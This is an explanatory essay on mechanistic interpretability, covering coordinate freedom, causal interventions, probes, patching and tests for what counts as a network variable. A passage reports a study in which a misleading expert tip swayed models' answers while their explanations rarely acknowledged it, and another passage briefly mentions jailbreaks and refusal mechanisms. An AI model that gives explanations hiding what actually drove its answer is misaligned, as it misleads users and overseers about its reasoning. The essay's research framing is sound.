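# Choosing the variables inside a neural network: neurons, directions, dictionary features, causal alignments and circuits

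## Why a trained network has no labelled variables

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes the order of the arithmetic, and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. They can do this without knowing how the finished network works, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), they almost never know. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. The paper divides the field's work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The first step is already difficult because training produces weights but no list of parts.

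The parts that matter most for an explanation are variables, meaning quantities that differ from one input to the next and that later steps of the computation use. To see where they might be, it helps to look at a single layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of learned constants b, and usually passes each entry of the result through a simple curve φ, the nonlinearity:

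h = φ(W x + b)

A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per position in the sequence. The weights are the same for every input while the activation vectors change, so the activations are the place to look for variables.

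A neuron is a single entry of the activation vector. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for every such entry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly reserves it for entries that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinearity to each one. The broad sense is more convenient when discussing both layers whose entries are singled out in this way and layers whose entries are not.

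A small example is a network that classifies pictures of single objects, each a red or blue egg or cube. One of its layers has two neurons. The first, h₁, is +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. The second, h₂, is +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. A red cube therefore gives the activation vector (1, 1) and a blue egg gives (−1, −1). The last layer turns these two numbers into four scores: h₁ + h₂ for "red cube", h₁ − h₂ for "red egg", −h₁ + h₂ for "blue cube" and −h₁ − h₂ for "blue egg". The network outputs the name with the highest score.

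### The comparison with a compiled program

In ordinary software, a programmer has already divided the program's information into named variables. To track an object's colour, the programmer creates a variable called "colour" and uses that name wherever the program needs the value. Compiling the program into machine code typically removes the names and leaves a long string of instructions that act on numbered memory locations. A reverse engineer has to work backwards from those instructions to understand the program.

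Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that interpreting a neural network is much like reverse engineering a compiled program. In his analogy, the weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or some combination of neurons to a variable. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, a weight only describes how one activation affects another, so it can't be understood until the activations are. The reverse engineer has no names for the variables, but the larger problem is that memory is one long row of bits, so they must first decide where each variable begins and ends.

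This is often easy with real programs, because processors operate on whole bytes and programs therefore tend to keep related information together in bytes instead of scattering it over unrelated bits. Olah suggests that nonlinearities have a similar effect on networks, since they act on one neuron at a time and so make it useful to keep one thing in one neuron. He concedes that many neurons do not hold just one thing.

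The analogy fails in one respect, because a trained network was never compiled from source code. For a compiled program, what the programmer wrote usually determines whether a guess about its variables is right. If a network has variables, something other than a programmer's intention must determine what they are.

### Freedom in the choice of coordinates

Suppose the next step of a network multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W. Take any invertible matrix R, that is, any re-mixing of the coordinates that one can undo. Then

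W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h)

The right-hand side describes a network with different activations, R h, and different weights, W R⁻¹, but it gives the same output as the original on every input.

In the example of the eggs and cubes, we can replace the two neurons with u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2. A red cube now gives (1, 0), a red egg (0, 1), a blue cube (0, −1) and a blue egg (−1, 0). If we also change the last layer so that the scores are 2u for "red cube", 2v for "red egg", −2v for "blue cube" and −2u for "blue egg", every picture gets the same scores as before. But neither neuron stands for colour or shape any more. The first, u, separates red cubes from blue eggs and is 0 for red eggs and blue cubes.

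Elhage and colleagues made this argument about word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words at its input. They argued that nothing makes one coordinate of an embedding more meaningful than any other direction in the space. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse into the final layer. All predictions stayed the same, but the geometry of the activations changed. Cain listed the ten nearest neighbours of each input before and after, and the overlap between the two lists (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list) averaged 0.72, so one or two of the ten had typically changed. Whether two inputs "look similar to the network" can therefore depend on a choice of coordinates that the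 network's behaviour does not fix.

Nonlinearities remove much of this freedom. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is (½, ½) in the mixed coordinates u and v. Mixing first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 1). Because the order matters, one can no longer insert R before the nonlinearity and cancel it afterwards. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys which changes each type of layer still allows. Purely linear layers allow any invertible R. With ReLU, one can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron by a positive constant if one divides its outgoing weights by the same constant. With tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, one can reorder neurons and flip their signs. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, allows only reordering, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

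Whether these are the only freedoms is a question of identifiability: whether the evidence, here the function a network computes, determines the weights up to harmless differences. For tanh networks it does under known conditions, and the only harmless differences are reorderings and sign flips. The weights of ReLU networks can differ in other ways. In the simplest case that Zhao and colleagues discuss, a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input, and its weights can take many different values without changing the function the network computes.

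Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain both kinds of space. Their feed-forward layers apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The residual stream, which runs between the layers, is a running total that each layer reads through one matrix and adds to through another, and no such nonlinearity acts on the total itself. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the residual stream of a transformer with 200 million parameters and rotated every adjoining matrix to compensate. This barely changed the model's loss, which was about 3.02 before the rotation.

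That model had a simplified normalisation step (the step that keeps the stream's overall size in check) with one scale for the whole vector. Llama and Qwen models learn a separate scale for each coordinate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that general rotations then no longer preserve the model's function, unless one first folds the scales into the neighbouring weights. Reordering the coordinates and flipping any of their signs still preserves it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, these changes moved no output score by more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error. GPT-2's normalisation first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and flipping signs individually changed its scores by more than 100. Two Llama or Qwen models can therefore compute the same function even though coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other.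 Sweeney concludes that the question "which neuron is this?" has no answer until someone fixes a choice of coordinates.

Training can make some axes special even where the architecture treats them all alike. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. With randomly chosen axes, those values would have been spread across many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute the extremes to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. These special coordinates do not seem necessary, since the model learned equally well when trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, and the extremes disappeared from the stream.

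In some layers, the architecture fixes the axes up to their order and scale, so it makes sense to ask what a neuron there stands for. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, but they warn that having one does not guarantee that individual neurons are meaningful variables, partly because a network can store more features than it has neurons (superposition).

### Causal models and interventions

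The claim that a later step uses a quantity is causal, and researchers have borrowed a precise language for such claims. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. In a graph of the model, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second.

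Their example is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 when A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 when A₃ and A₄ match, and the output C is 1 when B₁ and B₂ match. When all the inputs are 0, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. If B₂ is then forced to 0, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C drops to 0. Overriding a variable in this way and letting the rest of the system run is called an intervention.

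A neural network is already a causal model in which every neuron is a variable and the weights supply the mechanisms. In this sense, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction*, we know all the low-level causal facts about it. We lack a coarser model that a person can follow, and the difficulty is that a system can have more than one. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which D₁ takes the place of B₁, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and C copies it. The values in each circuit determine those in the other, and the two circuits give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to interventions. Forcing B₁ to its opposite value flips the first circuit's output, while forcing D₁ to its opposite value leaves the second circuit's output unchanged.

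Interpretability researchers have a few procedures for investigating such questions in real networks, and all of them are easy to apply to the eggs and cubes.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from outside the network using the activations. To train one, we collect the activation vectors for many pictures, label each picture "red" or "blue", and fit a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ to the labels. The fit will put the weight on h₁, and the probe will classify every picture correctly. Because probing doesn't change the network, it can show that the activations contain the information but not that any later part of the network uses it.

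An intervention on the network sets an internal quantity to a chosen value. For a red cube, the network's activations are (1, 1). If we force h₁ to −1, the last layer receives (−1, 1) and the output becomes "blue cube". Mueller and colleagues measure such a change by the indirect effect, which is an output score in the normal run minus the same score under the intervention. Here the score for "red cube" falls from 2 to 0, so the indirect effect is 2.

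Ablation is an intervention meant to remove information, usually by setting a quantity to zero or to its average over many inputs. Setting h₂ to zero for the red cube gives (1, 0). "Red cube" and "red egg" then tie at a score of 1, and both blue names score −1, so the output still identifies the colour but no longer the shape.

Activation patching takes the new value from another input. When the network runs on a blue egg, h₂ is −1. If we then run it on the red cube and replace h₂ with that −1, the output is "red egg", with the colour of one picture and the shape of the other. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the neuron actually takes the pasted value for some pictures, whereas no picture of an egg or a cube sets h₂ to zero.

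### One layer, three descriptions

All of these procedures must be applied to particular variables. The examples above used h₁ and h₂ because the layer came with a description of its two neurons. Suppose instead that a researcher has only the trained network and twenty pictures to run through it, and wants to write down what the layer computes.

One description has two variables, colour and shape. The layer works out each of them, and the last layer combines them into a name.

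A second description has four variables, one per type of object: "is a red cube", "is a red egg", "is a blue cube" and "is a blue egg". Exactly one of them is true of any picture. They are also easy to find in the activations. For example, the sum −h₁ − h₂ equals 2 for a blue egg, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a red cube, so a cut-off at 1 picks out the blue eggs. In this description, the layer identifies the type of object and the last layer looks up its name.

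The third description is a table with twenty rows. Each row lists one of the pictures, the activation vector it produces and the name the network outputs. The only variable is which picture the network is given.

All three give the right output for every one of the twenty pictures. What would make one of them the network's own?

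## Tests for a variable beyond correlation

A candidate variable is any internal quantity that someone proposes as something the network computes with. Philosophers, statisticians and interpretability researchers have each proposed conditions that a good variable should meet. There is no agreed list, but the main conditions fit into six tests: the variable should be decodable, the network should use it, it should play the right role, it should be possible to set it separately and unambiguously, it should be proportionate to its effects, and it should predict the results of interventions that were not used to choose it. A variable can pass some of these tests and fail others.

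### Decodable

The weakest test asks whether a probe can read the candidate's value from the activations. Colour passes easily, since the probe only needs h₁.

A probe's success means little by itself, because it may only show that the probe is flexible. A real layer may have thousands of neurons, and with only twenty pictures, some weighted sum of them will usually fit any labels, even ones chosen by tossing a coin. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for probes of language models, called a control task. Each word gets a random label, and the same kind of probe is trained on those labels. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is poor evidence about the network.

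A network can also store a variable that no linear probe recovers well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which a single number h stores two yes-or-no properties of the input, f₁ and f₂, as h = f₁ − f₂. Each property is present with a small probability p, independently of the other. The best linear probe for f₁ explains only half of its variance, however rare the properties are. A probe that applies a ReLU to h explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 1%, because it errs only when both properties are present and cancel out.

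### Used

Suppose the layer had a third neuron, h₃, equal to +1 for large objects and −1 for small ones, and the last layer gave it a weight of zero. A probe could decode size from h₃ without error, but the network would not use size to choose a name. Setting h₃ to any value would leave the output name unchanged.

Trained models show the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts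 how people categorise it.

Showing that a network uses a variable requires an intervention, but a large enough change to a layer will often alter the output regardless of what the change represents. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that put a misleading tip before multiple-choice questions. The tip was a sentence reporting that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was (X), where X was wrong. It raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The models' explanations afterwards rarely attributed the answer to the tip. Of the four models in the full study, three did so in at most 1.8% of cases and the fourth in 6.4%.

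Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model still uses the tip's identity, meaning which option the tip named, while producing the explanation. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted that identity with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Intervening along this direction produced the largest effect in the study, clearly larger than the effect of a random direction with matching geometry. By the usual standards, the direction was decodable and the model used it. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction with the same procedure but scrambled labels, so that it could not represent the tip's identity. Intervening along this second direction, with changes of comparable size, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence for use had little to do with what the original direction was supposed to represent.

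If a candidate fails such a control, Eftekharizadeh calls its use "not established". The failure doesn't show that the network doesn't use the candidate's information, because the network may use it by another route. A pass still requires a fair comparison between the real and control interventions. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the two interventions in that comparison changed the activations by unequal amounts.

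Interventions can also understate how much a network uses a component. When researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text), later parts of the network sometimes compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a successful activation patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that the component is necessary, since another pathway might have the same effect.

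### In the right role

The mixed coordinate u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 combines colour and shape, but someone who knew only u might take it for the network's colour variable. It is higher on average for red objects than for blue ones, and changing it from 1 to −1 in a red cube turns the colour in the answer to blue. The same change also alters the shape, so the full answer becomes "blue egg". And u is 0 for both red eggs and blue cubes, so its value doesn't distinguish their colours.

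A variable that plays a given role must have the right value for each input and the right effects downstream. A colour variable, for example, should have one value whenever the object is red and another whenever it is blue, and changing it should change the colour in the answer but not the shape. The neuron h₁ meets both conditions, while u meets neither.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using zebra finches as an example. Briefly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, but if surgeons destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. They recommend first stating the proposed role, then deriving from it where and when an intervention should have effects, which quantities should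 change, and which should stay the same.

Whether a quantity has the right values depends on what it is about. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, or carrier, of a representation from its content. The lines on a map are the carrier and the territory is the content. In the small network, h₁ is the carrier and the colour of the pictured object is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Olah and colleagues used the word both ways in a 2020 paper on circuits. They wrote that "features are connected by weights", where features are parts of the network, but also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where features are parts of the picture.

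The two sides of this distinction need different experiments. If every red object in the twenty pictures is also shiny, h₁ might carry shininess instead of colour. Intervening on h₁ cannot show which it carries, because the answer will switch between "red" and "blue" either way. Finding out requires changing the input, by showing the network a dull red cube or a shiny blue one.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and presented this as extracting the model's internal belief. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes often relied on properties that correlated with truth in the training data and might not generalise. They also argued that a representation counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first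 problem and intervened on activations to address the second. According to Williams and colleagues, shifting activations along the directions Marks and Tegmark had found made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence than a probe alone, although a quantity can also pass tests of use and role spuriously.

### Separately settable and unambiguous

Total cholesterol is the classic example of a bad variable. To a first approximation it is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol in the blood, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use an invented population in which each kind is either low or high:

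| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets someone's total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 10% or 80%, depending on how the doctor does it. The overall rate in this population is 48%, so the same instruction could help or harm. If every available drug happened to act on LDL, total cholesterol would seem to pass the earlier tests, because one could measure it, change it, and see the risk move in the expected direction. A randomised trial would produce a single number and would not reveal how much that number depended on the choice of drug. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts a similar problem in real research, where some dietary experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered heart disease,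 while others found the opposite.

The mixed coordinate u has the same defect, because setting it to 0 can give either "red egg" or "blue cube", depending on the other coordinate, v. Fixing v as well removes the ambiguity, but then the result is about the pair rather than u alone.

The philosopher James Woodward and others take such cases to constrain the choice of variables. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, states that X is suitable for studying an effect on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. The same intervention can therefore be well defined for one effect and not for another. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a population where the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, however the total is made up. In that population, setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease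 but an ambiguous effect on a disease that depends only on HDL. When the ambiguity is serious, Dong recommends replacing the sum with its parts. Making the intervention precise by holding one part fixed would amount to intervening on the other part anyway. When the ambiguity is mild, the sum may be worth keeping, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases.

Experimenters must also decide beforehand what counts as setting a variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A by mistake. He keeps trying until A stays the same, and she says her prediction was correct. But she would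 have accepted no other result, so she would have said this even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading of "intervene", every causal model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every test by intervention. Sofia's mistake is easier to avoid in a neural network because an experimenter can specify exactly which numbers to overwrite, though they must still do so before seeing the output.

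In the egg-and-cube layer, colour and shape are easy to set separately, because h₁ and h₂ can each be +1 or −1 and every combination is the activation vector of some real picture.

The four variables "is a red cube", "is a red egg", "is a blue cube" and "is a blue egg" behave differently. A red cube gives (1, 1) and a red egg gives (1, −1). Adding these vectors to switch on both variables gives (2, 0). Both variables are on at that point, because h₁ + h₂ equals 2, as it does for a red cube, and h₁ − h₂ equals 2, as it does for a red egg. But no picture produces (2, 0), and the network's output there is a tie. No activation vector can switch on both "is a red cube" and "is a blue egg", because the first requires h₁ + h₂ to be above 1 and the second requires it to be below −1. Of the sixteen joint settings of the four on-off variables, seven are arithmetically impossible, five require activation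 vectors that no picture produces, and four occur.

This refutes the object description if the description consists of four separate variables that can each be switched independently of the others. But it might have only one variable, object type, with four values. Woodward requires the values of a single variable to exclude one another, as McDonald notes in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*. Such a variable can't be set to "red cube" and "red egg" at once, so (2, 0) isn't a failed prediction of this version.

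*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) offers an intermediate option, in which a causal model can include rules that no intervention may break. For cholesterol, the rule is that the total equals LDL plus HDL, so no intervention can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. One could likewise keep all four object variables and add the rule that exactly one is on. Intervening on one of them then requires disconnecting the others from their usual causes and letting the rule determine their values. The rule settles what happens when "red egg" is switched on, since the other three must go off, but switching "red cube" off is as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol to medium, because any of the three remaining objects could take its place.

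The rule that exactly one object variable is on holds because every picture shows a single object. If the network also had to handle pictures of a red cube next to a red egg, the rule would fail, and the network's behaviour at (2, 0) would be fair evidence against a description that predicted it incorrectly.

### Proportionate

The table of twenty pictures passes every test so far if we treat it as one variable with twenty values, since the values exclude one another and each determines a single activation vector. But it seems far too detailed.

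The philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality addresses this fault. In his 1992 example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet paint chip. The question is whether she pecked because the chip was scarlet or because it was red. McDonald follows Woodward in treating this as a choice between two variables. One has the values "red" and "not red", and the other has a value for every shade. Interventions on either can make Sophie peck. But every change in the red-or-not variable changes what she does, while many changes of shade, such as from taupe to cyan, do not. The red-or-not variable is therefore proportionate to her pecking, because it includes the distinction that affects whether she pecks and leaves out those that don't.

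By the standard of proportionality, the table is too fine, because swapping one red cube for another changes the picture but not the name. Colour alone is too coarse, because it leaves open whether the answer is a cube or an egg. Object type matches the four names exactly, and so do colour and shape together. The test therefore rules out the table but does not distinguish between these last two descriptions. Proportionality, like ambiguity, is relative to an effect. If another part of the network estimated the object's size, a finer description might be right for that part.

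Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the interventionist account has too few constraints on variables for this to work. A variable whose only values are "cyan" and "scarlet" seems as proportionate as "red or not red", since each change in it also changes whether Sophie pecks, but it gives a plainly worse explanation. McDonald replies that a variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities, and a chip could also be olive green. If the chips came from a factory that made only cyan and scarlet ones, the cyan-or-scarlet variable would be acceptable. This seems a good answer, but somebody has to say which possibilities are relevant, and a different range can favour a different variable.

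Philosophers also disagree about whether causation requires proportionality or whether proportionality only improves explanations. Critics of the stronger view point out that Socrates would also have died if he had eaten hemlock instead of drinking it, so drinking it seems disproportionate to his death, yet it killed him. McDonald defends the stronger view by arguing that when we say drinking hemlock killed Socrates, the only relevant alternative is not drinking it. For a neural network, the weaker view implies that the twenty-row table is a poor description rather than a false one.

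### Predicting new interventions

The range of inputs can completely hide an error in a description. If the twenty pictures show only red cubes and blue eggs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, and a researcher might conclude that the layer has one variable, colour, stored twice. A probe can read this variable. Copying both neurons from a blue egg into a red cube changes the answer to "blue egg", as the description predicts. The variable's two values are easy to set and match the two correct names exactly. The description therefore passes all five earlier tests on these pictures.

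The next test copies only h₂. If h₂ were just a spare copy of the colour, the network should answer with one of the two familiar names, or perhaps show a tie between them. Instead it answers "red egg", as in the earlier activation patching example. The description failed on the first new kind of intervention, even though it had matched every result used to form it.

Shi and colleagues' most demanding standard is that an account should predict "internal and behavioral counterfactuals it was not fitted to". The counterfactuals must be new because one can make any description fit known results by adding an exception for each surprise. This is much like testing a classifier on held-out examples. Predictions about interventions are also more informative than predictions about further inputs. Geiger and colleagues' two circuits gave the same output for every input and differed only when someone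 forced a variable to a new value.

This test can also separate the two descriptions that proportionality did not rule out. Suppose researchers have the full range of pictures but have only replaced the whole activation vector. Object type predicts all those results, and so do colour and shape. For the same h₂ patch, the colour-and-shape description predicts "red egg" before anyone runs the network. Object type, as a single variable, gives no prediction for replacing half of its carrier. Researchers could look up which object has the vector (1, −1), but that would use the two-part structure that the object-type description left out. Colour and shape do better on this test because they predict more, but this doesn't show that only one set of variables could pass all six tests.

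### Rungs of causation and levels of claims

Joshi and colleagues propose another way to grade such evidence, based on the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests.

The lowest rung is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. The middle rung is intervention. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which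 a jailbreak worked. The answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a further causal model.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals are easier to test in a network than in a patient, because anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again with one neuron changed, whereas nobody can give the same patient the other drug on the same day. A counterfactual about "refusal" or "colour" is still difficult, since one must first decide which neurons to change and which to hold fixed. The ladder doesn't help with that decision because it grades evidence about variables that someone has already chosen. Evidence about total cholesterol can reach the middle rung just as evidence about LDL can.

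In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They graded the wording largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". About half of the claims could be read as belonging on a higher rung than their evidence. The researchers attributed this mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

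Shi and colleagues use six levels of claims about a feature, by which they mean a property of the input that the network stores along some direction:

| Level | What the claim requires | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder does better with the activations than a chosen predictor does without them | Decodable |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Decodable |
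| Identification | A method recovers the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | None |
| Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | None |
| Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Used; in the right role |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals beyond those used to fit it | Predicting new interventions |

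None of the levels requires a variable to be unambiguous or proportionate. The levels also don't form a strict order, and Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that one implies the next. A decoder can recover a feature's values even when the data leave its direction undetermined. Recovering the direction does not establish that the network uses it. For example, one could find the axis of the size neuron h₃ exactly, although that neuron has no effect on the answer. Even the twenty-row table satisfies functional substitution on its own twenty pictures, because looking up each picture's stored activation vector and passing it to the last layer always gives the right name.

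## Single neurons

The simplest candidate variables are the neurons themselves. They are already part of the network, so finding them does not require training a probe or any other extra model. A computer can also intervene on them one at a time, covering every neuron in a layer of 1,280. Mueller and colleagues point out that even the groups of neurons form a finite list, although a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ groups, far too many to try. Directions can't be listed at all, because there are infinitely many ways to weight the neurons.

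Another argument, suggested by Olah, is that the nonlinearity makes it useful to keep one thing in one neuron. For example, if a neuron stored the difference between two unrelated quantities, ReLU would output zero whenever the second was larger, and later layers couldn't recover the size of either quantity from that output.

### The residual stream

The second argument does not apply to a transformer's residual stream, which has no such nonlinearity. Some coordinates take extreme values in trained models, which might still suggest that these axes are meaningful, so the cause of those values matters.

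Kurtosis is high when a few numbers in a list are much larger than the rest. If a model stored everything along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found much higher values in their 200-million-parameter model, but almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

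They suspected the Adam training algorithm. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale the update to each weight separately, it stayed near 0, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but did its rescaling in a rotated set of coordinates, which also nearly eliminated the extreme values.

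The axes of the residual stream are therefore special mainly because of how Adam computes its updates. This explains why a few coordinates become very large, but it gives little reason to expect each coordinate to represent one meaningful quantity.

### Neurons against random directions

Even where the architecture favours neurons, they may not be more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Early studies of image classifiers disagreed about this.

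Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked at which images activated a neuron most. They used a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, and tested both on images held out from training. The top images for one neuron in the digit network all had a round lower stroke. The top images for a random direction also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. Judging by eye, they concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

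Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). They studied the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Each unit applies the same weights at every place in the picture, so it produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the areas people had labelled with each of 1,197 concepts, such as "lamp" or "striped". The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. They counted a unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04, and summarised the layer by the number of different concepts detected.

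They then rotated the 256 axes at random. The rotation lost no information, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The egg-and-cube layer shows how both results can be correct. The neuron h₁ is highest for red objects and the mixed coordinate u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 is highest for red cubes, so the top pictures for each have something in common. Suppose the four types of object are equally common, the available labels are "red" and "cube", and a coordinate counts as active when it is above zero. Then h₁ matches "red" perfectly, with an IoU of 1, but u is active only for red cubes, which are half of the red objects and half of the cubes, so its IoU with each label is 0.5.

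The result also depends on the labels. If "red cube" were a label, u would also score 1. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any concept absent from their dataset, so the 80% drop concerns only concepts that people had chosen to label. The drop is still better evidence than comparing top images by eye, because the score also counts places where a concept appears but the unit is inactive. It shows that neurons in this layer matched ordinary visual concepts much more often than random directions did, but not that the network used those neurons to classify pictures.

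### Selectivity and importance

In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that seem easiest to interpret are also the ones that matter most. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

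In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage from removing it. The rank correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

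This is another form of the gap between decodability and use, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, Morcos and colleagues did not measure whether units respond to something much narrower or broader than a class, such as fur. Second, if two units carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm even though the network needs that information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts a later study that confirmed the result for single units but also removed many units together, and the joint removals suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

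Ablating a trained network also can't show whether it needed selective neurons to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that these neurons were important in the first passes through the training data. Some individual neurons clearly matter. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues found units with recognisable meanings and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the single neuron as a hypothesis to test in each case, which seems right given how mixed these results are.

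### Neurons with several meanings

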